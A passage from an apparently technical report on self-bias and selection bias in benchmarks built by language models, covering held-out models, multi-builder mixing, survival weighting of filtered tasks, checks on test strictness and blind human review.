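expected shared failures = F₁ × F₂ / T

Two solutions that each fail 3 of 10 tests would share 0.9 failures on average by chance. If they share all three, their overlap is 3 standard deviations above chance. Across all pairs of solutions, the overlap averaged 2.04 standard deviations above chance on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input. Some of this overlap occurs because some tests are harder than others.

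Solutions from the same model overlapped more than solutions from different models, by 0.36 standard deviations on ordinary tests and 0.78 on edge cases. Using a builder that isn't one of the tested models removes this extra overlap. Mistakes common to all models remain, but they let wrong solutions from every model pass, which inflates the scores without necessarily changing the ranking.

The overlap also varied widely between pairs of models. It averaged 0.80 for gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but 2.40 for Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2. An outside builder can therefore overlap more with one scored model than with another, even if all three come from different companies. Measuring the overlap on a trial set would be a better way to choose a builder than relying on which company developed it.

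### Held-out models

A held-out model attempts the benchmark only after the tasks are final. If the benchmark also ranks held-out models correctly, its results reflect more than how well the tasks suit the models used to build it.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EVALBUILDER*, used this check on agents that try to replace an expensive benchmark with a cheap one:

1. An agent receives the scores and transcripts of seven visible models on SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench 2.1.
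2. It has 16 hours to write about 50 new tasks, with scoring code, that rank those seven models in the same order. It can try out drafts on the visible models, but the software blocks requests to any others.
3. After the agent submits its benchmark, the researchers collect fresh answers from the seven visible models and three held-out ones.
4. They count how many pairs of models the new benchmark puts in the same order as the original.

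The table gives the share of pairs in the right order. A held-out pair includes at least one held-out model.

| Builder | Terminal-Bench, visible pairs | Terminal-Bench, held-out pairs | SWE-bench, visible pairs | SWE-bench, held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 38.1% | 58.3% | 55.0% | 59.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.7% | 58.3% | 70.0% | 13.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.1% | 33.3% | 55.0% | 31.8% |
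| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 41.7% | 55.0% | 68.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 61.9% | 75.0% | 50.0% | 68.2% |

A random order would get about half the pairs right. Across the ten benchmarks, the agents got 56% of the visible pairs right and 51% of the held-out pairs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's version of SWE-bench had the best result on visible pairs, with 14 of 20 correct, but got only 3 of 22 held-out pairs right. Without the held-out models, it would have looked like one of the better benchmarks.

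Of the builders, Claude Opus 4.7 ordered held-out pairs most accurately, tying with GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench. But Claude Opus 4.7 is also one of the three held-out models, and another, GPT-5.5, is related to GPT-5.4. Zhu and colleagues hid the held-out models' scores and transcripts from the builders, but a builder could still write tasks that suit itself or its family. If Claude Opus 4.7 belongs near the top of the ranking, a bias in its favour would put more pairs in the right order and so look like accuracy. Held-out models should therefore come from families that supplied no builder.

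Testing a few extra models costs little compared with building a benchmark, but it provides little evidence. Three held-out models form only three pairs, and Claude's version of SWE-bench gave all three models the same score. Most new benchmarks also have no trusted ranking to compare against. Researchers can still use held-out models to separate how much a builder gains on its own tasks from how difficult those tasks are, as in the table of every builder against every evaluated model.

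### Several builders at once

Yuan and colleagues developed Silencer to reduce self-bias when the builders are also on the leaderboard. It has four steps:

1. Each builder proposes topics and other attributes for the questions. Every builder then sees all the proposals and merges the best into its own list, so its questions range beyond the subjects it would choose alone.
2. After the builders have written their questions and answer keys, a randomly chosen builder rewords each question without changing its meaning.
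3. All the builders answer each question. The question's author compares their answers and reasoning with its own, and can correct the answer key.
4. Silencer combines the benchmarks, taking more questions from those that agree with the rest.

The weights in the last step start equal. Silencer averages each model's relative score over all the benchmarks and measures how closely each benchmark's scores correlate with those averages. It then gives more weight to benchmarks with a higher correlation and repeats the calculation until the weights settle.

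The next table shows the average self-bias as Yuan and colleagues added these steps to BenchMaker.

| Version | Mathematics | Language understanding | Commonsense reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single builder | 0.121 | 0.080 | 0.110 |
| With shared topics, rewording and corrected answers | 0.100 | 0.052 | 0.093 |
| Then mixed in equal parts | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| Mixed by weight instead | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

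Across all three subjects and both methods of writing questions, self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009, and the correlation with human-written benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833. Equal mixing accounts for more than half of the drop in self-bias in every subject. Correcting the answers raised the accuracy of the answer keys only from 87.7% to 89.2%, as graded by o3-mini, so about one answer in nine was still wrong.

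Mixing questions from several builders reduces self-bias largely by dilution. When three models each write a third of the questions, a self-bias of 0.100 should shrink to about 0.033. With seven equal builders, it should shrink to about 0.014. The measured values were 0.031 and 0.008. Weighting reduced the bias further, from 0.008 to 0.005, with seven builders, but only from 0.031 to 0.030 with three, so a team with only three builders can reasonably skip weighting.

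Diluting the bias by splitting the task-writing among several models is fair only to those models. Suppose five models each write a fifth of the benchmark, and each gains 10 points on its own tasks. Each model's overall score rises by 2 points, which cancels out when the five are compared with one another. A sixth model that wrote no tasks gets no gain, so it looks 2 points weaker relative to the others than it is.

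Having many builders also doesn't guarantee variety. Two of Yuan and colleagues' seven builders were versions of GPT-4o, and three were Qwen models or derived from one. If models gain on tasks built by any member of their family, giving each model an equal share favors the larger families, so giving each family an equal share would be safer. Weighting by agreement has a related weakness, because if four builders make the same mistake and a fifth avoids it, the fifth builder's benchmark will disagree with the others and lose weight.

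Building the benchmark with Silencer takes about 30% more tokens than building it without. The increase would probably be larger for code, because correcting the tests by comparison would require every builder to attempt every task in a working copy of the repository.

Two of the studies of shared coding mistakes suggest how much such comparisons could help. In Nogueira and colleagues' experiment, a majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the improvement expected if failures were independent. When all five programs came from the same model, the vote achieved only 24% of the expected improvement. Ron and colleagues found that voting among three programs reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. The worst trio failed 419 times per million inputs, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. Voting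 removed the unusual mistakes, but when two of the three programs shared a mistake, the majority answer was still wrong.

If only one model builds the benchmark, another option is to remove its most repetitive material. Xu and colleagues compared each text with the five most similar texts by the same model, based on the character sequences they shared. They then used three different methods to choose which 50 of 200 texts to keep. The table shows the resulting bias when an independent metric scored the translations. Negative numbers mean that a model did better on its own texts.

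| Texts kept | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 most repetitive | −0.240 | −0.296 | −0.205 |
| 50 at random | −0.207 | −0.240 | −0.053 |
| 50 most varied | −0.170 | −0.195 | 0.045 |

Keeping the most varied texts, rather than a random selection, reduced the bias by about a fifth for Gemini and GPT-4.1. Claude's bias was already small and moved just past zero. The filter requires four times as many texts as the benchmark will use. It had no significant effect for GPT-4.1 when the models also judged the translations. A coding version could drop tasks with near-identical descriptions or tests, but varied tests can still share a wrong assumption.

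### Correcting for the tasks a filter dropped

The simplest way to check a filter is to set aside a random sample of tasks before filtering and also score every model on that sample. If model B leads A by 11 points on the filtered benchmark but ties with A on the sample, the filter is a likely cause. This test is imprecise when the samples are small. With 150 filtered tasks, 100 unfiltered ones and the correlation of 0.5 assumed earlier, the difference between B's leads on the two sets has a standard error of about 6 points, so even an 11-point distortion could be mistaken for chance.

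A builder can also adjust the scores on the filtered tasks. Survey statisticians do something similar when some people are less likely than others to end up in a sample. If k is a task's chance of surviving the filter, each surviving task gets a weight of 1/k:

weighted score = sum of 1/k over the solved tasks ÷ sum of 1/k over all surviving tasks

The table applies this to the earlier example, in which A and B are equally good and the builder keeps only the tasks that A fails.

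| A's chance of solving the task | Chance of survival | Tasks kept | Weight of each | A's weighted successes | B's weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 90 | 1.11 | 10 | 30 |
| 50% | 50% | 50 | 2 | 50 | 50 |
| 90% | 10% | 10 | 10 | 90 | 70 |
| Total | | 150 | | 150 of 300 (50%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

Weighting restores the tie, but ten tasks carry a third of the total weight, so the result is only as precise as an unweighted score on about 69 tasks. The builder must also run A repeatedly on every task to learn each task's chance of survival. Mistaking a 10% chance for 5% would double the task's weight.

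Weighting fails for tasks that have no chance of passing the filter. Suppose A never solves the first hundred tasks, solves the second hundred half the time, and always solves the third hundred. The filter keeps all of the first group, about 50 of the second, and none of the third. With weighting, the surviving tasks can represent the first two groups but not the third, so A scores 25% and B, with the same chances as before, scores 40%, when both should score 50%. The weight 1/k is undefined for the third group because k is zero. No other weight would help, because the surviving tasks contain no information about how the models do on the missing ones.

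The builder can correct the bias by keeping a random share of the tasks that the filter would drop. If A fails 150 of the 300 tasks in the original example, the builder keeps all 150 with a weight of 1, plus a random 30 of the 150 that A solves, with a weight of 5. Both models then have an expected score of 50%. The builder sets the survival rates and so doesn't need to estimate them. The 180 weighted tasks give about as much precision as 100 unweighted ones. The drawback is that the benchmark includes some easy tasks, which raise the headline scores.

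This works equally well for judgement filters, but only for tasks that reach the filter. In SWE-rebench, for example, projects that the set-up agent can't install have almost no chance of entering the benchmark unless a person installs some of them by hand.

### Testing the tests

A test that passes on the reference solution may still reject other correct programs. Running it on several independently written solutions can expose this. If three programmers fix the duration library and only one fix raises `DurationError`, a test that requires that error will reject the other two.

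Nogueira and colleagues used a thorough version of this check for the 224 problems in their study:

1. GPT-5 mini wrote scripts to generate test inputs, and a second GPT-5 mini agent checked that the inputs obeyed the rules of the problem. GPT-5 mini did not take part in the evaluation.
2. Human-written solutions supplied the expected outputs.
3. The researchers ran each set of tests on three randomly chosen human solutions and measured how much of the code the tests exercised.
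4. They made small automatic changes to those solutions, such as replacing one comparison with another, and counted how many of the altered programs the tests caught.
5. They examined the altered programs that passed and the code the tests missed, and added tests by hand where necessary.

The finished tests ran 96.7% of the lines in the human solutions and caught 86.1% of the altered programs. Some of the altered programs they missed behaved exactly like the originals, so no test could have caught them. GPT-5 mini could influence the scores only through its choice of inputs, since people had written the programs that produced the answers. The evaluation included two other OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 mini and gpt-oss-120b, and that choice could still have biased the scores of models from the same family.

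Three solutions will expose only the strictest tests. If a test rejects 30% of correct programs, there is a 66% chance that at least one of three independent solutions fails it. If it rejects 5%, the chance is 14%, and ten solutions raise it to only 40%. These figures assume the solutions are independent. Solutions from three models may all use the same error type or function name, so human solutions are better for this purpose.

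The wrong solutions used to check a benchmark's tests also need to be varied. Small automatic changes to correct programs produce errors that resemble slips, but they are unlikely to produce a misreading of the task, such as treating "1h 30" as one hour and thirty seconds. Builders can add failed submissions from people and from several model families. If the tests catch most of one family's wrong programs and far fewer of another's, they probably favour the second family.

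Contest problems suit this method because they attract many human solutions and usually have one correct output. Nogueira and colleagues dropped six problems that allowed several correct outputs. A GitHub issue typically has only one accepted fix, so a benchmark builder would have to pay other programmers to write more solutions. That may be affordable for a hundred tasks but not for thousands.

### Human review without the model's verdict

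Reviewers who know that a model has flagged a task may look for a fault until they find one, or overlook faults in a task it approved. They should therefore review a mixture of flagged and unflagged tasks, without knowing which models solved them, and record their own judgement before seeing the model's. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro only partly met this standard, because the engineers reviewed only flagged tasks and could consult the automated analysis.

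AutoDataBench shows why a model's judgement needs an outside check. In an early run, Luo and colleagues' model judge accepted new tasks that were copies of the originals with the nouns changed, on the grounds that they required materially different work. A later measurement showed that six of eight such tasks shared between 74% and 94% of the original wording. Luo and colleagues now have a script compare the two texts first, and the judge must reject the task if every difference is a renaming. Simple scripts like this cost little to run and don't share a model's blind spots, but they catch only faults that someone has defined in advance.

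Reviewing only Harvest's 132 finished tasks is a much smaller job than reviewing every candidate. If two people each spend half an hour on every finished task, the review takes 132 person-hours, and later rebuilds need reviews only for new tasks. Jha and colleagues raise the main objection to human review, that it is too slow for a benchmark that needs regular rebuilding, and they are right if people have to review every candidate.

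If even that is too slow, people can review a random sample of both accepted and rejected tasks at each rebuild. Jha and colleagues checked Claude's work on Harvest in a similar way, so this is practical. The sample shows roughly how common faults are and whether the model's judgement has become worse since the last rebuild, but it doesn't remove faults from the tasks nobody reads. Human reviewers also make mistakes, as they did with SWE-bench Verified, but their mistakes are less likely to match those of one model.

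### Choosing among the safeguards

| Safeguard | What it reduces | Main cost | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builders from families off the leaderboard | Own-task and family advantages | Fewer models to compare, or a weaker builder | Mistakes shared across companies |
| Held-out models | Unnoticed fit to the models used in construction | Extra runs | Few comparisons, often with no trusted ranking |
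| Several builders | Any one builder's advantage | About 30% more tokens in Silencer | Shared mistakes, and a disadvantage for models that built nothing |
| Removing repetitive material | Features typical of one builder | Four times as much material | Most of the bias for some models |
| Random unfiltered sample | Unnoticed selection bias | More tasks to run | Tasks lost before the sample |
| Weighting by survival chance | Selection bias in the scores | Less precise results | Tasks with no chance of survival |
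| Several correct and wrong solutions | Tests that are too strict or too weak | Programmers' time | Rare correct approaches and unfamiliar mistakes |
| Human review without the model's verdict | Faults the model overlooks | Reviewers' time | Faults outside the sample, and human error |

A team with a small budget should probably start with an outside builder and a random, unfiltered sample, because neither requires much expert time. If the leaderboard has to include models from the builder's family, the team should add builders from other families and have its reviewers spend their time on the tests.

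Readers can't judge any of these choices unless the benchmark's authors report them. A benchmark paper should disclose:

- **The exact version of every model that helped.** PRDBench's authors, for example, left out the version of Claude.
- **What each model did.** This includes the prompts, settings, number of attempts and any information the model saw, such as the reference solution.
- **Which evaluated models belong to a builder's family.** A mark beside their names on the leaderboard is enough.
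- **The discarded tasks.** Each needs the reason for its removal and the model results or verdicts behind it. If the tasks are private, the authors can publish the number removed at each step.
- **How people checked the tasks.** Readers need to know how many tasks the reviewers read, how the authors chose them, and whether the reviewers had seen a model's verdict.
- **Scores with and without each builder's tasks.** Kamiński and colleagues did this for DynamicMCPBench. If one model built the whole benchmark, the authors need a second set of tasks from people or an unrelated model to make the comparison.
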